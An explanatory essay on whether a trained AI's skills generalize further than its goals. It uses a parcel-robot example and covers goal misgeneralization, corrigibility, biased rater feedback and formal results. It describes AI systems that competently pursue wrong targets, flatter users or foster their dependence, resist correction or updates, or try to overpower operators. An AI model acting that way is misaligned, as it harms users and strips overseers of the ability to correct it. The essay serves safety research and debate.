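# Do an AI's skills generalize further than its goals?

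## What the claim says and where it came from

The asymmetry claim in AI safety is that when a trained AI system meets situations its training did not cover, its skill at bringing about outcomes will persist across a wider range of them than its pursuit of the outcome its trainers wanted. The usual slogan is "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where "generalize" means to keep working in new circumstances and "alignment" means pursuing what the system's makers intended. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rely on this claim, because a system that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong outcome can do a great deal of damage, whereas one that loses its skill usually just stops working. Researchers disagree about whether the claim is true, and some defend the reverse.

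### The robot and the blue door

Suppose engineers want a robot to carry parcels through apartment buildings and leave each one at the door with the recipient's name on it. The robot learns the routes by trial and error over many thousands of attempts, and it receives a score, the *reward*, for each parcel it brings to the right door. Training adjusts the robot toward whatever behavior raises that score. The result is a *policy*, a learned rule for choosing the next movement from what the cameras show. In every training building, the recipient's door happens to be the only blue one.

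The engineers' *intended target* is a parcel at the door with the right name. The robot's *target* is whatever outcome its behavior drives toward. We can't tell from the training buildings whether that is the named door or the blue one, because every successful delivery there fits both descriptions. "Take it to the blue door" is a *proxy*, meaning that it matches the intended target in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

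*Steering competence* is how well the robot finds the lift, gets around obstacles and reaches its destination. We can judge this regardless of what the destination is. Similarly, two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. This comparison comes from *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

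Now the robot starts work in a building where the recipient's name is on a green door and a stranger lives behind the blue one. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the robot met in training and how often each occurred. This building is outside that range, or *off-distribution*. Four things can happen there.

| | Intended target kept | Intended target lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence kept** | The robot finds the green door with the recipient's name and leaves the parcel there. | The robot crosses the building just as deftly and leaves the parcel at the stranger's blue door. |
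| **Competence lost** | The robot keeps turning toward the named door but cannot get up an unfamiliar staircase. | The robot jams in the stairwell on its way to the blue door, or circles the lobby, heading nowhere in particular. |

The asymmetry claim predicts the upper right cell, a smooth delivery to the wrong person. The word "lost" is imprecise here, because nothing in the robot has to change on the way to the new building. It may have been heading for blue doors from the start, and the new building is the first place where that makes a difference.

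The cells in the bottom row are harder to tell apart than those in the top row, because it is hard to infer a system's goal from its behavior when it no longer acts competently toward anything. Still, the lower left cell has real examples. Some robots choose their movements by searching through possible plans, using an objective that the designers wrote by hand. In a new environment, the search may fail to find a good plan even though the objective is still the one the designers chose.

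The two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment, predate the claim. Mikulik (2019) proposed them in *2-D Robustness*, objecting to the habit of treating robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, as a single number. With two axes, more robustness is not always better, because for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave that competent pursuit of the wrong objective the name now commonly used for it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first experiments meant to produce it. They contrast it with capability failure, in which a system stops doing anything sensible. They argue that an incompetent system risks only accidents, while a capable agent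 with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The distinction also matters for fixing failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans ahead using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should make incompetent failures rarer. But if the part of the system that scores plans is systematically biased, the improvement can make matters worse, because the policy plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

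### Yudkowsky, Soares and Kumar

The prediction about which cell to expect got its current wording in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.) Earlier in the list, he explains that nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it, so its good behavior has to generalize from safe training to dangerous use. Its competence has to generalize too, or the AI could not do anything important enough to be worth the risk. In items 21 and 22, he argues that, by default, only the competence will generalize.

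Item 21 contains the sentence that people quote: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Yudkowsky's reason is that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct a wrong target that happened to perform well in training. His main example is human evolution. In item 22 he reaches the same conclusion from a different premise, that general competence has a fairly simple underlying structure and alignment does not. The timing differs slightly between the two items, since the gap opens once capabilities generalize "far" in item 21 and once they generalize "at all" in item 22. Yudkowsky may not have intended the difference, but whether experiments on modest systems count as evidence depends on it.

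The same year, Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made the claim the center of his essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain game characters switch them off, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, and its restraints fail while its abilities keep improving. Soares argues that many kinds of training pull a system toward the same general competence, but what the system uses that competence for is a "free parameter" that nothing pulls toward the trainers' choice with comparable force.

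Soares acknowledged that parts of the essay summarized a view without arguing for it. Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, thought that neither author had given a very detailed case. In 2022 he spent a few hours collecting nine arguments for the claim and seven against, and invited others to add more. People had evidently been using one slogan for several different claims. Some of the arguments concern how training works, while another is that companies will put more effort into capability than into alignment. One argument on the other side is that commercial pressure will smooth out any sudden jumps in ability, which is an objection to a different claim.

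### Three readings

On an *order* reading, the claim is that when a system fails outside its training conditions, its goal usually fails before its skills do. Testing this would mean moving many trained systems away from their training conditions in small steps and recording whether each one's first failure is of goal, as when a robot competently delivers to the wrong door, or of skill, as when it gets stuck on the stairs. The sample has to be fair. Researchers who set out to produce goal misgeneralization choose environments in which a proxy differs from the intended goal, so their successes show that goals can fail while skills hold up, but not how common this is compared with the reverse.

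A *range* reading compares the full extent of the two things, and it is the closest match to the slogan's "further". Let C be the set of new situations in which a system stays competent, and T the set in which it still pursues the intended target. The claim is then that C is larger than T. Situations that belong to both sets add equally to each, so the claim comes down to a comparison of the leftovers:

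size of C − size of T = (size of C outside T) − (size of T outside C)

The first leftover is the upper right cell of the table, and the second is the lower left. Perfect deliveries and total breakdowns either cancel out or are never counted, no matter how many a tester collects.

The order and range readings can lead to different conclusions. A robot might pick the wrong door in the first repainted hallway and then lose its footing on the next unfamiliar carpet. Its goal failed before its skills did, but it stayed competent with the wrong goal through only one small change in its surroundings, so the gap in range is tiny.

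The range reading compares sizes, but new situations have no natural unit of measurement. A tester who repaints doors will find that the robot's competence outlasts the target, while one who adds staircases to buildings with blue doors will find the opposite in the same robot. A convincing test would have to draw its situations from a source not chosen to favor a result, such as the buildings the robot will serve, or vary many features at once. It would also need a way to score competence without assuming the intended target, and Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious measure.

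The *threshold* reading, based on Yudkowsky's word "once", is that the gap opens only when systems become very capable. On this reading, weak systems are not evidence against the claim, whether they break down or behave well. Soares said in advance that nobody should be reassured if language models do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions. He noted that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think chimpanzees with enhanced minds would be more willing to give up their hunger drives to spread their genes.

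Soares said he would count a better technical understanding of intelligence as evidence, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without the predicted breakdown, but he could not say beforehand which thresholds. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is harsher, and calls the case made in the later book by Yudkowsky and Soares unfalsifiable.

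The complaint is strong against the threshold reading as long as nobody names the threshold. It is much weaker against the order and range readings, which anyone can test on existing systems. Researchers could also get evidence on the threshold reading by putting a series of increasingly capable systems through the same changes of situation and measuring the gap between how far their skills and their goals generalize. If the gap widened from one system to the next, that would support the reading. If it steadily closed, that would not refute the reading, but its defenders would have to explain why the trend should reverse.

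### Sudden jumps

Soares's essay also introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities start to work well far outside its training and its alignment fails to follow. The phrase has since come to cover the asymmetry claim itself. The *Sharp Left Turn* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines the scenario as one in which capabilities generalize across many domains during training while alignment properties do not. This definition is nearly the same as the asymmetry claim and doesn't mention speed.

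Yudkowsky had treated fast gains in capability separately from the claim about generalization, predicting them in item 15 of MIRI's list, several entries before that claim. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the scenario into three main claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, the alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, and humans will be unable to intervene. It marks as optional the further claims that abilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time and that this will happen abruptly. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also discusses the claim about generalization separately, alongside the opposite claim.

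Either proposition could be true without the other. The delivery robot could improve a little every month for ten years and still take parcels to blue doors, or it could become vastly more able overnight and go on delivering by name. Speed affects whether people can correct a wrong target. If progress is slow, the engineers hear about misdelivered parcels while the robot is still easy to stop and retrain. After a sudden jump, the robot might already be impossible to stop when the first clear sign of trouble appears.

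### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

The claim is also often misread as a prediction that AI will fail to understand what people value. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building specifies a greater distance between her and the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The story is easy to read as being about a machine too unintelligent to understand the request, and some readers concluded that the worry had been refuted because language models understand such requests easily.

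In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejected that reading. The essay was about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much one would have to get an AI to *want*. Yudkowsky denied ever believing that a superintelligence would find those values hard to predict or understand. The debate around Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) was about the same point. One side thought that the common sense of language models should have changed the minds of MIRI's researchers. The other replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Barnett's own argument was narrower than either position. Barnett argued that a model that will accurately state how good an outcome is gives people a usable measure of value, which is more than they would get from a system that understands human values but keeps quiet or lies.

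Understanding what the developers want doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it. Even with software that reads every nameplate and correctly answers questions about who lives where, the robot can still roll up to the blue door. A training algorithm shapes a model's goals by selecting for good scores, and it also has biases unrelated to what the developers want, such as a bias toward simple solutions. As Ngo and colleagues point out, the model does not look over the possible goals and adopt the one its developers intended.

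The asymmetry claim is compatible with machines understanding people, so a language model's excellent answers about ethics are only weak evidence against it. They are still some evidence, because a robot must be able to read names before it can deliver by name. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated to be honest, but observes that current models acquire such concepts very early in their development, from a vast amount of human writing. It is an open question whether learning these concepts early makes the intended goal easier to instill.

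### Targets without minds

The claim uses words like "goals" and "wanting", but it doesn't depend on whether a machine has desires. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket motors and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because of the work they do. Likewise, the chess program Stockfish steers, because whatever its human opponent tries, the game ends with the opponent's king in checkmate.

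Soares also describes wanting in terms of behavior in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. They wouldn't need a theory of what was going on inside it, only to see that its behavior kept returning to one outcome despite a variety of obstacles. Shah and colleagues use the same behavioral criterion in their definition, which requires neither an inner representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

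Some arguments about AI risk rest on stronger assumptions than this. When Ngo and colleagues argue that future systems may seek power, they assume policies that choose actions by predicting which ones lead to favored outcomes. That is an assumption about internal machinery, though not about feelings or consciousness. The asymmetry claim doesn't require that assumption, because someone who thinks the delivery robot is purely mechanical can still count how many parcels end up with the stranger.

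## Why the world corrects bad skills but not wrong goals

The most common argument that an AI's skills generalize further than its goals is that it gets feedback on its skills from the world in any environment, but gets feedback on its goals only from people. Yudkowsky wrote in his list for MIRI, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions."

Suppose the delivery robot's map shows a corridor between two wings of a building, but builders have since walled it off. The robot's software predicts open floor and its cameras show a wall, so the robot can detect the mistake without anyone reporting it. Because it can't reach its destination that way, it marks the corridor as closed and looks for another route. It would make the same correction whether it was heading for the named door or the blue door, because the wall is in the way of both.

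Later the robot leaves the parcel at the stranger's blue door. Its cameras show what it predicted, a parcel at a blue door. The name on the door is wrong, but that doesn't affect getting parcels to blue doors, so nothing changes.

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a standard U, its trainers intended a standard V, and it predicts the results of its actions with a model M. The agent picks the action with the highest expected U according to M. If M is wrong, some outcomes will differ from the predictions, often by scoring lower on U, which gives the agent a reason to revise M. If U differs from V, an outcome can score as well on U as the agent expected and terribly on V, but the agent doesn't consider this difference when it chooses actions. Even an agent that could rewrite itself would use U to judge whether to replace U with V, and a future self that pursues V will usually bring about less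 of what U favors.

Yudkowsky's version is mostly about corrections during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, will fix a faulty way of forming beliefs because faulty predictions increase the error. It won't fix a target that does well on the training cases and badly elsewhere, because that target adds no error during training. After training, the system has to correct itself, which it can do only if it checks its results. A robot that replayed a memorized series of turns would get stuck at the new wall. This may be one reason to limit the claim to systems whose capabilities already generalize far, since weaker ones can't correct themselves. The corrections may also be temporary. In January 2025, Byrnes observed that released language models could correct themselves within a conversation but, unlike a person, could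 not then delete the mistaken idea from their permanent knowledge.

### Logarithms and dependence

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which Lucius Bushnaq wrote in August 2026 at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Bushnaq imagines a model trained on logarithm problems whose answers nearly always start with 2. The model learns a sound method for calculating logarithms, because it still has to get the other digits right, but it also learns a habit of starting its answers with 2.

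Now someone needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, and the habit produces 2.699. A quick check exposes the error, because 10 raised to the power 2.699 is only 500. If the model skips the check and uses the number in a program, the program may crash or may simulate a suspension bridge in a storm badly. The model is trying to produce a good simulation, so it traces the fault and redoes the calculation without the habit. Bushnaq limits this claim to flaws small enough that the model can still think clearly about what went wrong. A model that had learned the habit and no sound method would have no other way to do the calculation.

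For comparison, suppose that some training data is meant to teach a model to be nice, but raters give slightly higher scores to flattery. The model ends up valuing things that seem nice and also, when it gets the chance, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it notices the second tendency in its own behavior. Bushnaq doesn't expect the model to fix this by default. It may dislike some of its tendencies and change them, but which ones it changes will depend on what it already values. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend the two into a new trait. The model can learn from a badly simulated bridge that its calculation failed, but a user's dependence gives it no sign of a mistake, because that dependence is partly what it was aiming for.

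People treat their own flaws in a similar way. A surge of adrenaline helps someone facing a tiger but hurts someone taking a math test, so test-takers who want to pass learn to calm themselves. Few people regard their use of contraception as a malfunction to correct, even though evolution selected for reproduction.

The dependence example assumes a particular reason for the model's behavior. A different model might encourage dependence because it values its users' welfare and wrongly predicts that people who rely on it will do better. Seeing those users grow lonelier would be evidence against that prediction, so the feedback argument applies only to the first model. The two models might behave identically for months, and a tester would have trouble telling from a few conversations which was which.

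The feedback argument also implies only that nothing pushes a wrong goal toward the intended one, not that something pushes it further away, so a slightly wrong goal could stay slightly wrong. That is enough for the asymmetry claim if small differences in goals lead to large differences in behavior in sufficiently strange situations, but the feedback argument doesn't establish that they do.

### Skill pays on almost any task

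Bushnaq's other main argument is about what training selects for. Engineers never get quite the training environment they think they have built, because labels contain mistakes, software contains bugs, and the model finds strategies that nobody considered. Training still builds general skill despite these errors, because general skill reduces almost any *loss*, the measure of error that training drives down. If engineers meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally gave it Spanish Wikipedia, it would be worse at recalling weather data than they hoped, but it might still know more than when it started. A video game with far more awkward controls than its designers realized may still teach a model to keep track of what it is doing over long stretches. A model can even gain skill by learning to cheat, since fooling a careful checker takes persistence and ingenuity.

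An error in the reward is much more likely to corrupt an AI's goal than its skills. Suppose the delivery robot's scoring software has a bug and counts a parcel as delivered if it is in front of any blue door, including the laundry room's. The robot still learns to use lifts and stairs. But whenever the laundry room is closer than the recipient, the robot earns its reward sooner by heading for the nearest blue door than by heading for the right name, so training favors going to the nearest blue door.

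Bushnaq's examples are subtler. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its math training thinking about whether calculus does any good. Training would then favor a less humanlike model that just does the calculus. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere model will score lower than an agreeable one. It is already a problem that many targets can fit the same training data equally well, but in these cases the intended target fits it worse than an unintended one. The system has the wrong target before it encounters anything new, so it is a little misleading to call this a failure to generalize.

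This argument is strongest for large and varied training. A robot that trains in a single building can get a perfect score by memorizing the route, and it learns very little about buildings. Bushnaq acknowledges a similar limit for cheating, where a model learns a lot only if the checker is good, because it can fool a weak checker with a simple trick. Bushnaq also doesn't measure how much being well-meaning would hurt a model's performance in training. A few wasted steps per problem might be too few for training to act on, or they might add up over millions of problems.

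### Raters hit back too

An obvious objection is that AI companies deliberately shape a model's goals by training it on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If raters see a model encouraging dependence, they mark it down, and gradient descent changes the model by the same process that corrects its arithmetic. This can work even if the reward would be unsafe to pursue at all costs. If trainers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, the training works if the model becomes more honest, even if "avoid penalties" would be a bad goal for it to have.

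The objection is right about failures that people can see. Yudkowsky's claim covers only targets that do well on the training cases, which excludes any that raters catch and penalize. His reply concerns what the raters miss. He argues in MIRI's list that human raters make regular, predictable errors. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, matter less as data accumulates, but more data doesn't remove a consistent bias. If raters choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers six times out of ten, a model trained on a million comparisons will learn that preference more exactly. Preference data can therefore be cheap and plentiful and still teach the wrong thing. A more capable model may learn the bias better, because the best prediction of what raters will say includes their mistakes.

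Engineers can correct these biases, but only if somebody notices them, and the people looking may share them. Some researchers want to give raters AI assistants, for example by having two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. That works if exposing a deception is easier than getting away with one, which may not always be true. Defenders of preference training can fairly reply that people are inconsistent mostly about borderline cases and reliably object to plans that would kill them. But people have to understand that a plan would kill them, which gets harder as plans get more complicated.

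During training, much of the feedback on a model's skills also comes from people. Engineers write the tests that grade a model's code, and a model can learn to pass a bad test without writing good code. So during training the two kinds of feedback differ only in degree, but the difference grows afterwards. The robot still corrects its map against the walls of every building it enters, while people correct its target only as long as someone checks the deliveries and can still retrain it.

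### Agents that want to be corrected

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a kind of target that might escape the feedback argument. He calls an agent *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. Most agents that designed a successor would give it their own preferences, including any distortions. A corrigible agent would try to give it the *overseer's* preferences. The agent might understand those preferences only roughly, but it would know that the overseer wants that understanding to improve.

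Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". Many slightly wrong versions of a corrigible agent would end up close to what people want, much as rain that falls anywhere on the sides of a valley ends up in the same river. Engineers could then specify human values inexactly, as long as they got close enough that the agent helps with the rest.

In the symbols used earlier, the agent's standard U now refers to V. Suppose the robot's target is "wherever the engineers want the parcel". A complaint about the blue door is then the same sort of evidence as a wall across the corridor, because it shows that the robot was wrong about a fact, which better predictions will help it get right. Christiano thinks the most important facts of this kind are easy to predict. An agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to know that they dislike being lied to, or that they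 want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. A smarter agent should find such predictions easier, so on this view the target would improve along with the skill.

It is hard to get such a target into the agent in the first place. Bushnaq accepts that a model could come to want whatever its trainers want it to value, but points out that training has to instill this desire too, and cleanly enough that it outweighs the others. Christiano concedes that his discussion of how easily an agent could predict its overseer mostly applies on the training distribution. He also grants that corrigibility learned in training could itself fail in new conditions, so it can't be the protection against such failures. And he warns about agents that cooperate only because cooperation serves their own long-term values. If those values differ even slightly from the overseer's, the agent and overseer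 become adversaries. The basin would correct an agent's mistakes about what people want, but it wouldn't restore an agent's concern for what people want once the agent had stopped caring.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that, outside a few simple examples, even a well-motivated AI must work out what human values are to be strongly corrigible, and that this becomes more important as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. A delivery robot can ask where a parcel should go, but an AI that could talk people into almost anything can't determine what they want just by asking, because the way it asks will influence the answer.

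The most detailed answer to Christiano is Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen compares AI developers to someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake, and the builder fixes them. Eventually the ship passes every available test, and the builder can learn nothing more from testing. But most of the hard work remains, because the builder still has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly.

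Gillen argues that developers know too little about how training shapes an AI's behavior in situations far from those it was trained in, such as after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Developers can train a model on examples of a bad behavior until it stops, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test.

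An AI that is willing to help correct its flaws may not be much help, because it may not know about them yet. One of Gillen's examples is a person who behaves well by imagining what an overseer would approve of, but only does this on matters where the overseer knows more. This works until the person knows more than the overseer about everything. The earlier good behavior wouldn't have revealed this limit to anyone, including the person.

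A commenter asked why an AI couldn't begin to drift and report it while still willing to. Gillen agreed that this was possible but expected most such changes to be fast, since noticing that one doesn't endorse a habit usually happens all at once. The commenter replied that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy. The speed of drift seems to be the crux, because if drift is gradual, a corrigible agent has time to report it, and Gillen's conclusion that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail" is too strong. Gillen reached that conclusion by imagining flaws that could pass every test and judging how likely they are, and acknowledges that this method could produce an overestimate.

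Other researchers have tried to design goals that lead an AI to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses the problem that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. It gives a mathematical method for converting nearly any goal into a version that leads the AI to accept updates without performing worse. Roughly, the agent chooses actions by the reward it predicts it would get if it could block an update without penalty, so it gains nothing by working to avoid one. Such an agent would let the engineers fix the blue-door problem, but they would still have to discover it themselves.

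Max Harms would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist. When Harms discussed the proposal with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, there had been essentially no benchmarks or training runs to test it. Until somebody tries it, it is hard to say whether training can produce the agent Christiano described or only one that resembles it in the lab.

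### One try, or no feedback

Bad skills can go uncorrected too, because an agent can repair a mistake only if it can detect the mistake and gets another chance. If the delivery robot's map leaves out an open lift shaft, the robot won't discover the error until it falls in, when it is too late to fix the map.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people. He writes in MIRI's list that science usually has unlimited retries, but he fears that alignment researchers will get only one critical try. He also warns that people who do brilliant work in fields with tight feedback loops might not do equally well elsewhere. The same warning seems to apply to AIs. An AI trying to overpower its operators for the first time would be doing something it had never practiced, and they might shut it down if it failed. The feedback argument gives no particular reason to expect it to succeed, and much better reason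 to expect lasting skill at something like programming, where failed attempts do little harm and are easy to spot.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that people can make progress even where outside feedback hardly exists. They built modern mathematics without proof assistants, the programs that check whether a formal proof is correct. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. Byrnes credits this to "discernment", a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which can improve with practice even without outside confirmation. He contrasts this with the view of an imagined cynic, who says that moral philosophy, economics, military strategy and law have made no real progress in fifty years because nothing tells their practitioners when they are wrong, and that armies give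 up bad strategies only after catastrophic defeats. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in the cynic's view but that it goes much too far.

Planning can also make up for the lack of second chances. Gillen's shipbuilder can't create a storm to test the ship, but can test the strength of each component and make conservative guesses about the waves. Similarly, a robot can slow down and probe the floor ahead. It has a reason to do this whichever door it is heading for, because falling down a lift shaft would prevent the delivery. So the asymmetry survives this objection in a weaker form. An agent that lacks feedback on its skill has a reason to seek it, but unless the agent already cares what its trainers intended, it has no such reason to seek evidence that its target is wrong.

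Checking its goals for contradictions won't necessarily show an agent that they are wrong, because wrong goals can be consistent. Taking every parcel to a blue door, for example, is a consistent policy. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's list that a choice of goals has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that many different sets of goals hold up when an agent examines them by their own standards.

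## Why training leaves the target open

An agent that checks its own goals may find nothing wrong with them, and the training data often can't reveal a problem either, because several different goals earn the same score on it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colors, and any of these preferences would still lead it to paint the barn.

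Shah and colleagues describe the general situation in standard machine learning terms. A neural network computes a function f from inputs to outputs, and which function it computes depends on θ, the full list of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training looks for a θ that scores well on the training data. Suppose that two settings do about equally well there but behave differently on the test data:

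score of f(θ₁) in training ≈ score of f(θ₂) in training, but f(θ₁) ≠ f(θ₂) on the test data

For the delivery robot, θ₁ might produce the policy of going to the named door and θ₂ the policy of going to the blue one. Both get the same training score, so which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with, and on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

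This can happen even when the feedback contains no errors. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trains on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A, and it learns to choose answers by their position rather than their content.

### A lemma about ambiguous training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem formally. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. It represents the AI's environment as a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which others. A new situation is a change to some of those variables. For the robot, the variables might include the colors of the doors and the names on them.

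As before, let V be the standard the trainers intended and U some other standard. A set of training situations has *goal-environment ambiguity* between V and U if, in every situation in the set, exactly the same policies do best by V as by U. U *substantially diverges* from V if, in at least one situation, every policy that does best by U does very badly by V. The blue-door standard meets both conditions when every recipient in training lives behind the only blue door in the building and recipients outside training don't.

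The lemma applies when training is ambiguous between a goal V and a substantially different goal U, and the training method might produce any agent that does best by V in training. In that case, the method might produce an agent that competently pursues U in new situations.

The proof uses an agent that acts optimally under U in every situation. In training, whatever is best under U is also best under V, so this agent gets a perfect score, and the training method might produce it. Because U substantially diverges from V, there is some new situation where the agent does very badly under V. It still acts optimally under U there, so this is goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure.

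Friedl and colleagues' proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption that the training method is *indifferent* between agents with perfect training scores, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. A method with a strong inductive bias can still count as indifferent if nobody knows which way the bias goes. But if the engineers knew that their method always preferred names to colors, the lemma wouldn't apply to their robot. The lemma also shows only that the wrong agent is possible, without giving a probability.

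The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer labels every training example correctly. The policies "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" then give identical answers throughout training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Even perfect labels leave this ambiguity if the engineer would make mistakes outside training. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the data favors the wrong policy, as it does with biased raters.

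### Twenty deliveries in a thousand

Training data is rarely completely ambiguous about the goal. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 training deliveries, earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it leaves at the named door and 0 for any other, and never gets lost. If the named door is always the blue one, the named-door policy and the blue-door policy both average 1.00. If it is a different door in 20 deliveries, the blue-door policy gets those wrong and averages 0.98, while the named-door policy still averages 1.00.

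The difference is 0.02, equal to the fraction of deliveries in which the two targets disagree. In a building where the name is never on the blue door, it would be 1.00.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about small differences like this one. Because training has limited time and computing power, the theorem assumes that it stops at some policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. If the fraction of training situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended target is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Engineers who would accept a robot with a score of 0.97 would therefore accept one that always goes to the blue door. Like the lemma, the theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

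Training can also miss the difference in other ways. It usually adjusts a policy after each batch of attempts. If a batch contains 50 deliveries drawn at random, name and color have a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of agreeing in all of them, and a batch where they always agree contains no evidence about which target is right. Early in training, other failures are also more common. If the robot gets lost on one delivery in ten, wrong doors account for only about 15 percent of the blue-door policy's failures.

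Even so, 20 deliveries may be enough to teach the robot the right target, because going by the name consistently scores higher in those 20 and no lower in the other 980. Those 20 deliveries also matter more as the robot improves. Once it gets lost only once in 1,000 deliveries, wrong doors account for about 95 percent of its failures, and going by the name is almost the only way left to raise its score.

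Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much evidence training needed in three simple simulations of a mouse in a maze. In the first, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key made sense, but the test mazes had 10 keys and only 3 chests.

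The researchers varied the fraction of distinguishing mazes from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy in the corner and key simulations until that fraction reached about 10 percent. In the dish simulation, about 1 percent was enough to correct it. Langosco and colleagues had already found that 2 percent was enough in the video game CoinRun. So we can't tell from the difference in reward alone whether 20 deliveries in 1,000, or 2 percent, would correct the robot.

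Engineers can also search for cases that distinguish one goal from another. A policy's *regret* in a maze is the gap between its score there and the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret mazes will find these and train the mouse on them. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of minimizing its worst-case regret will also come within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available mazes, which rules out goal misgeneralization on those mazes.

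All the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked in the corner mazes when 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing, but each method failed in some cases where such mazes were rarer. In the key simulation, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also requires a reward that is correct in the rare cases. Somebody can check a delivery by looking at the nameplate, but an engineer who can't find the subtle bug can't supply the correct label for it.

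### Skills are underdetermined too

The same reasoning applies to skills. The robot may have learned a way of climbing stairs that works on every staircase in training and no others. Many navigation policies could get perfect scores in the training buildings and then fail in different ways elsewhere.

The lemma's assumptions also allow for an agent that acts perfectly in every training situation and stands still in every other. Its training score is perfect, so an indifferent training method might produce it too. The lemma therefore gives no more reason to expect goal misgeneralization than to expect an agent that freezes in new situations.

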